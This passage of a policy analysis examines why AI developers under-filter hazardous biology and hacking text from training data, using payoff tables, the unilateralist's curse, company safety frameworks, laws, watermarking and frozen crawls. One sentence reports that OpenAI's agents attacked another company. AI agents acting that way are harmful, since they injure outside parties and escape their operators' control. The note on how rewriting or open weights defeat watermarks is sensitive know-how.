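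A should repeat the recall test on every new crawl, even if it has not changed the filter. New models write in new styles, users post the models' answers in new places, and both can change r_m. Each time, A would add answers from recently released models to the test set and keep the old ones for comparison. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a filtering failure only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it may require retraining from scratch. Running a few hundred documents through the filter beforehand takes almost no compute by comparison.

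## Why developers acting alone do not solve the problem

Better recall tests would show developer A how much hazardous text gets past its filter, but they would give developer B no reason to put less of that text on the web. B would bear the whole burden of filtering its own data but receive only part of the benefit.

B has to build and run the filter, which also removes harmless documents and may make B's model less useful in neighbouring subjects such as vaccine research. These drawbacks look modest in biology, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data at little expense and without harming general knowledge. They are probably greater in hacking, because customers pay for models that write and repair software.

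In return, B gets a model that is harder to misuse. The rest of the benefit goes to others, including A, whose next crawl contains fewer hazardous pages. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the decision. A cleaner web is also a public good, because B cannot stop anyone from using it and one developer's use leaves just as much for the others. A can therefore free ride, benefiting from the cleaner web without contributing to it.

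### A payoff table for two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose filtering costs a developer 5 units and brings it 3 units of benefit through its own safer model. When the other developer filters, the cleaner crawl is worth another 3 units. The table gives the results under two assumptions about who gains from a cleaner crawl.

| Who filters | If a cleaner crawl helps every developer | If it helps only developers that filter |
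|---|---|---|
| Both | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Only A | A: −2, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 0 |
| Only B | A: 3, B: −2 | A: 0, B: −2 |
| Neither | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If a cleaner crawl helps every developer, A does better by not filtering, whether or not B filters. A gets 3 instead of 1 if B filters, and 0 instead of −2 if B does not. B faces the same payoffs, so neither filters, although both would be better off if both did. If a cleaner crawl helps only developers that filter, each should filter if it expects the other to. But if each doubts that the other will filter, neither may do so, and both would gain nothing.

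The leakage example suggests that a cleaner crawl mainly helps developers that filter. Removing the 20,000 model-written documents would cut the number of hazardous documents A trains on from 9,000 to 5,000, or by 44 per cent. For a developer with no filter, the number would fall from 120,000 to 100,000, or by about 17 per cent. This is mildly encouraging, since B would then need only to be confident that A filters and would not need compensation, but B may have no way to check.

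The table may also overstate how much a developer benefits from a cleaner crawl. If the benefit is 1 unit instead of 3, each developer gets −1 when both filter, and both would refuse even a binding agreement to filter. The public might gain far more than the two companies lose, but neither company's payoff includes that gain.

### Adding up contributions and depending on the weakest

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, but that other rules matter in practice. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount available to everyone equals the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a coast maintains one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in where the wall is lowest, and extra height elsewhere does not help.

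Contamination of a crawl roughly adds up across developers, so every developer whose models produce fewer hazardous pages reduces the total. But a malicious user needs only one capable model without the protection, so what that user can obtain depends mostly on the least protected capable model.

Suppose ten other developers each account for 2,000 hazardous pages in A's crawl. If those developers filtered their training data, four-fifths of these pages would be removed, and A's own filter would miss one in five of the rest.

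| Developers that filter | Hazardous pages in the crawl | Pages A's filter misses | Can an attacker still use an unfiltered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 | 12,000 | 2,400 | Yes |
| 9 of 10 | 5,600 | 1,120 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 4,000 | 800 | No |

Each developer that starts filtering reduces A's leaked pages by 320, but the attacker's position does not change until the tenth one starts.

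Neither the simple sum nor the weakest-link rule fits exactly. Users who get a poor answer from a filtered model may try another one. If they took half of the failed requests to the one unfiltered developer, the crawl with nine filtering developers would contain 12,800 hazardous pages instead of 5,600. The total would then depend more on the least careful developer than it does in a simple sum. The risk from attackers depends less on that developer than a pure weakest-link rule implies, because some attackers will use whatever model they already have, and an unfiltered model that is too weak to help makes no difference. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and Other Public Good Games*, analyse such intermediate cases, which they call "weaker-link" goods, and treat Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as the extreme.

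Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Under this rule, a person who contributes less than the others lowers the amount for everyone, including themselves, and nobody else can make up the difference. But this discourages free riding only among participants who value the good. A developer that thinks the hazard is exaggerated, or that earns more from an unfiltered model than it expects to lose, has no such reason to contribute.

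### Using B's model directly

Safety would still depend on the developer with the weakest filtering even if no model-written page ever entered a web crawl. Suppose that developer A's filter catches every hazardous document and developer B publishes an unfiltered model of equal ability. A's filter keeps A's model from explaining a dangerous laboratory technique, but someone who wants the explanation can download B's model instead.

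Users can also combine the two models, since a filtered model can still work with hazardous text in its context. If A's model is better at planning or finding mistakes, a user could ask B's model for the missing facts and paste them into the prompt of A's model. This takes minutes, while text that returns through the web can reach a model only after a crawl and a training run.

Developer A's filter reduces risk more when A's model is the most capable one available, because no unfiltered model can yet take its place. Moonshot gave a similar reason for removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

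### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers are able to release a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study a general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew the design of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the design together and published it.

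In the mathematical model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but estimates its value with random error. If the action is harmful, the agent with the most favourable estimate is most likely to go ahead. The group therefore acts too often even though no individual is selfish or biased. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four agents would do so about 50 per cent of the time.

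If each of N developers independently has a probability p of releasing a capable unfiltered model, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If there are ten developers and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing one, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, which leaves about a 65 per cent chance of at least one release. If all ten face the same choice again with their next models, the chance of at least one release over the two rounds is about 88 per cent.

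The 10 per cent figure is invented, and real developers' decisions are not independent. They read the same research and may run the same safety tests, so they can all be right or wrong together. Suppose that half the time a misleading test raises every developer's chance of release to 18 per cent, and the rest of the time that chance is 2 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one release falls to 52 per cent. If all ten developers always made the same decision, that chance would be 10 per cent.

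Differences between developers, by contrast, raise the chance of a release. If nine developers would never publish such a model and one certainly would, the average probability is again 10 per cent, but a release is certain. This may be closer to reality than ten equally cautious companies, since some developers publish weights as a strategy and others rarely do.

B may also release an unfiltered model because a rival already has, or because it expects a rival to do so soon. Following a rival's release doesn't change the chance that at least one unfiltered model is released, but it increases the number of such models and so the number of hazardous pages that reach A's crawl.

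Bostrom and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no communication between agents. Each agent assumes that everyone else has decided against the action, and asks whether it would still look worthwhile. In one version of their model, this raises the estimated value above which an agent should act from zero to 0.54 with two agents, or to 1 with four. A developer could apply such a rule to its own releases immediately. But the rule protects the public only if the most eager developer follows it, and that developer may also expect to make money from the release, which the model does not include.

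Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history does not clearly favour holding back. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most people with access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, cites this admission to argue that acting without others' consent has usually done good. The objection has some force for open-weight models in general but less for unfiltered ones, because most benefits of open release do not depend on weapons-relevant biology. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the curse is more serious when nobody can undo the action, as with published weights.

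### How safety frameworks treat rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both address rivals' conduct in their safety frameworks, which set out when a company will restrict or delay a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that such a release could make severe harm more likely and its own safeguards less able to prevent it.

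If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release by a rival, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. How much the clause permits depends on what OpenAI counts as an increase in overall risk. Applied to filtering, the same reasoning would let A drop its filter once B's unfiltered model is public, because attackers already have what they need. But A's users would then also start to post hazardous text. In the example with ten developers, each developer that stops filtering adds 1,600 hazardous pages to the next crawl. A risk assessment based only on what attackers can already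 obtain would leave out those pages.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause may change.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from February 2026, goes further in making the company's conduct depend on its rivals'. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

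An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a model. Two of its three commitments cover only "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The other, on matching a competitor's better protections, has no such limit.

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
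- If all competitors that have or will soon have highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits the case in which a careless rival is close behind. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says the company would strongly consider pausing in cases the list does not cover, but does not commit it to doing so.

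Anthropic also limits how it may use the argument that other developers are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, describes another reason for the new policy. Under the old one, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

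Neither company's clause on rivals mentions pretraining data, so the clauses are relevant to filtering only by analogy. Anthropic also plans to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other developers do. The protections it lists, such as output classifiers, access controls and security against theft, apply to a finished model and do not change what it learned in pretraining.

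### Reasons to filter anyway

Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage that rivals avoid. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and that the new requirements slow its releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own to stop, since its agents had attacked another company. A developer whose model only adds hazardous pages to the web is unlikely to face such direct consequences.

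Filtering has private benefits too. If someone used B's model in an attack, B could face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation, and a record of careful filtering would help its defence. Filtering may also make a release possible. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and OpenAI has to consider fine-tuning when it tests a model whose weights it plans to publish. Monitoring and account bans cannot prevent misuse of published weights, so keeping the model below "High" is one of the few ways to publish them.

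In the payoff table, an additional private benefit of more than 2 units makes filtering worthwhile whatever the other developer does. For biology, where filtering seems to have few drawbacks, this may already be true for some companies. But lawsuits and headlines depend on what outsiders can see. A company could earn much of the credit with a low-recall filter, and A would still find most of the hazardous text in its next crawl. The release benefit also goes mainly to developers of open-weight models, because developers of closed models can rely on output safeguards instead.

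The chance of a release also depends on how many developers could make one. If only three could publish a capable unfiltered model, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release would be 27 per cent instead of 65. A few large companies may also produce most model-written text. If three of them produced 90 per cent of the 20,000 hazardous pages in the earlier example, filtering by those three would cut the total to 5,600, the same result as filtering by nine developers of equal size.

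A few developers may account for most of the hazardous pages, but no published count shows how the pages divide among developers. If so, the crawl would be easier to clean, because A would need the cooperation of three companies instead of nine. This would do little to prevent direct use, since a small developer responsible for one page in a hundred can still publish the unfiltered model that an attacker downloads.

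## Whether filtering can become an industry-wide norm

Filtering is worth more to developer B if B can count on other developers to filter too. A norm could provide that assurance, whether governments write it into law or companies adopt it voluntarily. A vague promise to "filter hazardous data" would not, because a company could fulfill that promise by removing a handful of documents.

### What a norm would have to specify

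An industry-wide norm would have to specify which hazards to filter. The Frontier Model Forum's report focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human direction. Of these, biology is probably the best suited to filtering, but "hazardous biology" could mean a few hundred laboratory protocols or most of virology. Outsiders can't tell which a company means without seeing its labelled examples, and the company has good reason not to publish those because they include dangerous documents.

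A minimum recall, say 95 per cent, means little unless developers agree on a set of test documents. A company could choose an easy set, such as scientific papers full of terms on the filter's list, and leave out hazardous forum posts written in everyday words.

The norm would also have to cover every stage of training. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's mid-training text and reinforcement-learning tasks. It could truthfully say that it filters, even if the model had learned about hacking in pretraining. Users cannot see at which stage a model learned about a subject. Several releases can share one base model, so the norm would have to specify whether a new release needs a newly filtered base.

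Testing needs rules of its own: who does it, on which version of the filter, and whether they repeat it for every new crawl.

Open-weight models need stricter treatment than closed ones. For a closed model, a norm might accept strong output safeguards in place of filtering, since either can keep hazardous text off the web. Output safeguards can't replace filtering for an open-weight model, so before publishing the weights, its developer would have to filter and test whether the knowledge returns after fine-tuning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and a filtering test could be one condition for the most open tier. They observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that outsiders cannot verify whether either follows its own safety framework.

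### What an auditor could check

An auditor with access to the developer's systems could check much more than the public can, but reading a random sample of the training data would be a very slow way to do it. Suppose again that about one page in 240,000 is still hazardous after filtering. If an auditor reads n random pages and finds no hazardous ones, then by the usual statistical rule the true rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 240,000, the auditor would have to read about 720,000 pages, which would take six years of full-time work at one page a minute.

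Reading pages that scored just below the filter's threshold would be more productive, because many of the misses should be there. But it would not reveal documents that the keyword screen let through before the classifier could score them.

Planting test documents would measure recall more directly. The auditor could build the same kind of test set that A might use, mix it secretly into the raw crawl, and count how many of the documents pass the filter. The developer would then delete those documents before training. If the filter caught 380 of 400, measured recall would be 95 per cent, but true recall could plausibly lie between 92 and 97 per cent. A norm with a 95 per cent minimum would therefore need either a larger test or a rule for borderline results.

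The developer could still cheat by running a stricter filter during the audit than during training, or by training on a different dataset. To make this harder, the auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the filtered data and compare it with the files the training program loads. The auditor would need access during the training run, when the developer has the most to lose from a leak of its methods.

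Tests of the finished model need no access to the data, but a low score does not show why the model gives poor answers on the subject. The model may have learned to refuse, it may be weak in general, or later training may have suppressed knowledge that fine-tuning would bring back. Wallace and colleagues dealt with the first two problems in their study of gpt-oss by removing refusals and comparing biology scores with general ability. An auditor of a closed model would need the developer to supply a version without refusals. Anyone can make one from published weights, so this part of the audit is easier for open-weight models, although by then it is too late to stop the release.

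### What developers report

Public documents contain much less information than such an audit would need. Companies describe filtering for weapons knowledge mainly when discussing open-weight releases and research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, mentions filters for personal information and for harmful content such as sexual material involving minors, but does not mention weapons. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification, but does not name a hazard.

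| Developer and model | Hazard named | Stage | Published evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open-weight, 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, especially biosecurity | Pretraining | Comparison with o4-mini found no clear effect |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (closed, 2025) | Personal information; sexual content involving minors | Not specified | None in the card |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (closed, 2025) | None | Not specified | None in the card |
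| Anthropic, experimental models (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Pretraining | Removed a third of the measured knowledge above chance |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight, 2026) | Hacking | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | 81.0% against 90.5% on the company's own test |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 (open-weight, 2025) | No safety filtering mentioned | – | – |

The last row comes from the survey by Casper and colleagues. Since some companies may filter without reporting it, the table could understate practice.

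None of the released models appears to come with a recall figure. The two open-weight developers that name a hazard filtered for different ones, OpenAI for weapons knowledge and Moonshot for hacking. A user who wanted both kinds of text could in principle get the weapons text from Moonshot's model and the hacking text from OpenAI's.

### Laws, codes and accords

Governments and industry bodies have written a lot about the safety of advanced models in the past two years, but only China's rules set numerical requirements for the content of training data. Those requirements mainly cover content other than the kind that hazard filtering removes.

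| Instrument | Status | Filtering of technical hazards from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum report | Industry guidance, 2025 | Recommends it alongside other safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Names it as one possible safeguard |
| California and New York frontier laws | Binding; New York's from January 2027 | Omit it |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Omits it |
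| China's generative AI rules | In force | Require filtering, chiefly of unlawful content |
| China's export controls | Draft, October 2026 | Omit it |

The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers and keyword filters as current filtering methods, but advises developers to combine them with other measures. It notes that developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably than experimental ways of limiting what a model knows. Its report documents members' practices and research but sets no minimum standard for them.

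#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they prepared their training data, including any cleaning and filtering, and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act does not require them to filter, and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

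The accompanying General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about safeguards for the most capable models. According to the law firm BCLP, measures that may be appropriate include filtering and cleaning training data, changing the model's behaviour, and giving access in stages. The Code's example of filtering concerns data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, so it is not clearly about weapons knowledge. A signatory could reasonably choose output safeguards instead of filtering.

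Still, the Code provides the best existing channel for checking a filter. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures against them. If a company lists filtering as one of those measures, the office can ask what was removed and how well the filter worked. Companies can comply with the Act without following the Code, but either way the Commission has been able to request information and access to models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

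The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the U.S. signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, declined to sign.

#### The United States

California's frontier law, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lets them choose their own safeguards, but if a developer committed to filtering in its framework, the state could penalise it for failing to filter. California could therefore enforce a filtering norm that companies had adopted voluntarily, without passing a new law. New York's RAISE Act takes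 a similar approach.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. Developers can meet this requirement in a sentence or two, which is far too little information to judge a filter's recall.

The computing threshold also excludes most of the developers whose participation is in doubt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. A norm with the same threshold would exempt every Chinese model released by 20 October 2026, including Kimi K3.

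The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The controls must monitor models' capabilities "during training and deployment around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

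The accord doesn't commit anyone to filter, because a company can monitor a dangerous ability without trying to prevent it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could include a standard test of filter recall. The auditors could then apply that test without any change to the accord.

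#### China

China already comes close to requiring developers to filter training data, but for different content. Özcan and colleagues describe its 2023 measures on generative AI services as concentrating on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In a 2024 technical document supporting these measures, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells developers to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is unlawful or harmful. Developers must then filter the rest and have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 per cent must pass. The rules mainly cover political, violent, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content, rather than accurate technical writing about pathogens.

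These rules show that a government can set numerical standards for data filtering, but the same standards would be useless for rare technical hazards. If one document in 240,000 is hazardous, a sample of 4,000 has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing one, and the corpus would pass even with 160 bad documents in the sample.

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), allowed public comment until 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the ministries prepare the final list.

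The draft restricts exports and does not regulate training data. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists a proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and evades detection above set thresholds. Another entry would ban exporting technology for making pathogens more dangerous by genetic modification or repeated passage through hosts, but it covers laboratory technology, not training text.

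Two entries do depend on a model's training data. China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", which the state considers most sensitive, and require licences for models trained on "important data", the next level down. The law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a model needs no licence if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and it meets conditions such as not reproducing the data in its answers. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain are also exempt, so these entries would have little bearing on hazardous pages from the open web.

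The draft treats open release leniently. It exempts technology already in the public domain, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI in the restricted categories, granted almost as soon as a company files (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua). ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

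The proposed ban on malware technology could nevertheless encourage filtering. If regulators applied the ban to general models, a developer could remove hacking data to stay below the threshold. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot announced its measures for Kimi K3.1 Pro the week after the proposal, although the company gave a different reason.

### Sharing classifiers, hazard lists and test sets

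Developers could also help one another filter without agreeing on a minimum standard. A small company may lack the biologists to decide what is hazardous or the budget to label documents, and would benefit if a larger one shared its finished classifier. Sharing lowers the cost of filtering for everyone, which matters most to developers that don't object to filtering but have little reason to pay for it.

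The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel that its members could use to share filtering tools. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that member companies signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Those categories include jailbreaks, data poisoning and weapons-related capabilities, but the description does not mention training-data filters or hazard lists. Members could add them, although small developers and companies outside the Forum would still need another way to get the tools.

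A good list of hazards is dangerous because an attacker can also use it to learn what to look for. O'Brien's keyword list reveals relatively little, because it came from proxy papers and includes many harmless words. If experts narrowed a list to the techniques they feared most, it would filter better but also help an attacker more. A shared classifier has the same problem even if nobody can read its rules, because someone could run it over a public crawl, sort the pages by score and read the top few thousand.

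Developers could limit this risk in several ways, each with a drawback. They could share digital fingerprints of known hazardous documents, which reveal nothing to anyone who doesn't already have the documents. But fingerprints match only copies or near-copies, so they would miss versions reworded by a chatbot. A trusted organisation could keep the classifier on its own servers and score documents for developers, but a large company would hesitate to upload its whole training corpus. The organisation could instead give the classifier only to developers that met security requirements, but this would exclude some that need it most.

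Test sets are easier to share safely. A government institute could keep a few hundred documents private, plant them in each developer's raw data under supervision, and report only the share that the filter caught. Keeping the documents private would also prevent developers from tuning their filters to catch them. The institute would have to replace the set from time to time, since developers would gradually learn what kinds of documents it contained.

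A shared filter would also give every developer the same blind spots. Suppose that A and B use the same classifier and it fails to recognise a technique. B's model learns the technique from documents that the classifier missed, a user posts the model's explanation online, and A's copy of the classifier may well miss that page too. If A used a different filter, it would have a better chance of catching what B's had missed. Developers would therefore gain more from sharing test documents and labelled examples than from all using the same filter, even though a shared filter would save more work.

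### Marking model outputs

Marking outputs is a separate norm that would help A even if B never filtered anything, because A could apply a lower threshold to marked pages.

The simplest mark is metadata, information stored with a file that identifies the program that made it. This works for images and documents that stay in their original files. When a user copies an answer from a chat window into a forum, the metadata is not copied with the text.

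A watermark, by contrast, is in the words themselves. In one common design, the program that generates the text uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, then slightly favours words from one half, often called the green list. A reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can count the green words, and an unusually high number indicates the mark. If a text of n words contains g green ones, the detector calculates

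z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

About half the words in unmarked text should be green, so its z-score is usually close to zero. A 200-word answer with 140 green words has a z-score of 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 130 million cases. A 50-word answer with the same proportion, 35 green words, has a z-score of only 2.8, which unmarked text would reach about once in 300 cases. Across a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, a test on 200 words would falsely flag about 16 pages, and a test on 50 words about 7 million. Short forum answers are therefore hard to identify reliably, and a user who rewrites or translates an answer weakens the mark further.

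A would also need a way to detect B's watermark. If B shares the key, anyone who obtains it can put the mark on human-written text or check whether an edit has removed the mark. B could instead run a detection service, but A would then have to send a very large number of pages to B's service and to every other developer's.

In the leakage example, A's filter missed 4,000 of 20,000 model-written hazardous pages. Marking could lower that number if enough pages carry a mark A can read. If 60 per cent of the 20,000 pages are marked, and A's stricter rule for marked pages catches 95 per cent of them, A misses 600 marked pages. It still misses one in five unmarked pages, or 1,600, for a total of 2,200. If only 20 per cent are marked, the total is 3,400, just 600 fewer than without marking.

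Open-weight models reduce the share of watermarked pages because anyone running one can turn off or weaken its watermark. People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards are also among the most likely to remove its watermark. Watermarking works best for closed models, whose developers can mark every answer, but these models need it least because their developers can also block hazardous answers.

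The EU's AI Act already requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and amendments that came into force in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. It also covers open-source systems, but it binds the provider, who cannot make a user in another country keep the watermark switched on. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, so an essay written by a person and polished by a model may carry no mark.

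China has required visible labels and hidden metadata labels on generated content since September 2025, while California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Labels stored in a file's metadata would provide little benefit when a crawler collects only plain text.

Detectors that work without a watermark could fill some of the gap, but the Chinese draft may make the best ones harder to share. According to Akin, it would require an export licence for systems that detect synthetic content with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall, and would ban exports of some detection systems used on cross-border data. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes the licensed category as highly capable technology for detecting AI-generated content or extracting information from videos and images. It is unclear whether regulators would include ordinary text detectors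 in that category. A developer that published its detector as open source could expect the automatic licence.

### Whether a norm could work

The best argument for a norm is that few companies would have to agree at the start. The six signatories of the White House accord, which include several developers of the most widely used models, have already promised to work on common standards. A biology filter requires little computation and, in the published experiments, reduces general ability only slightly. Moonshot's decision, whatever its actual effect, shows that a Chinese company competing on open weights can remove hazardous data and still release a model that users rank highly, so rivals can no longer argue that filtering would necessarily make their models uncompetitive.

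Governments also agree more about the hazards than their rivalry might suggest. The American accord, the Frontier Model Forum's report and the Chinese draft all cover cyberattacks and touch on biological dangers. Xie and Huang report that the Chinese commerce ministry cites the risk of non-state groups obtaining such tools as a reason for control. This overlap could be a starting point for a common list of hazard categories, though the two countries would find it much harder to let each other's auditors inspect training data.

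However, no existing instrument defines adequate filtering, and a vague norm could make matters worse. Companies would earn credit for filters that nobody had tested, and A might check text less carefully when it came from models it believed to be clean. Companies also have a reason to publish before a strict rule takes effect, as the Chinese draft illustrates. A filtering norm with a long notice period might bring forward the unfiltered releases it was meant to prevent.

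International rivalry is a larger obstacle to filtering hacking data than to filtering biology data. Governments and companies want models that find software flaws, both to repair their own systems and to avoid falling behind, so each has reason to suspect that another will keep the data. By contrast, hardly any developers would lose customers by removing instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible. A biology norm could also begin with two steps that need neither new legislation nor Chinese participation. Each company could make a public commitment in its safety framework, which California could then enforce for the companies its law covers, and the accord's external auditors could run a recall test. Without Chinese developers, though, the norm would leave out many of the most popular open-weight models.

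Even if every developer adopted filtering, people could still use the unfiltered models they have already downloaded. Most of the benefit of a norm adopted in 2027 would therefore come some years later, once newer models had largely replaced the old ones in everyday use. The norm would hinder an attacker only where the newer models, without filtering, could do something dangerous that the old ones could not.

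## Whether frozen or curated text can remove the dependence

A norm needs other developers' cooperation, but developer A can change what it collects without them. If A excludes web pages published since language models came into wide use, B's hazardous text cannot reach A through a crawl. A could reuse old crawls, accept new text only from selected sources, remove pages that look machine-written, or combine a large old collection with a little new text.

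### Reusing old crawls

To build a frozen corpus, A would take crawls from before a fixed date, clean and filter them, and train every later model on the result. Much of the material is already available. DCLM-Pool, a public collection, contains the text of every Common Crawl release up to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) extends that collection.

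The date a crawler copied a page is a more reliable basis for a cutoff than the page's own publication date, which may be wrong or missing. A page in a 2021 archive cannot contain an answer from a 2024 model. Older models such as GPT-3 wrote some web text, but Visokay and colleagues treat the amount before 2022 as negligible. They estimate that the machine-written share of pages rose by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023, so a cutoff in late 2022 would admit little more machine-written text than an earlier one.

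Text collected up to a later cutoff contains more model-written material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes Dolma 3, a training collection whose web pages come from 104 crawls ending on 31 December 2024. Judging by the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues give, models had written or edited about 16 per cent of English-only pages by January 2025. The share in Dolma 3 is probably lower, because many of its crawls are older. If A reused Dolma 3, it would keep any model-written hazards already in the collection, but later releases could not add more.

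In the worked example, a 2022 cutoff reduces leakage from 9,000 documents to 5,000. The remaining 5,000 are human-written, and freezing the corpus does not remove them. An old crawl may even contain dangerous pages that their owners have since taken down.

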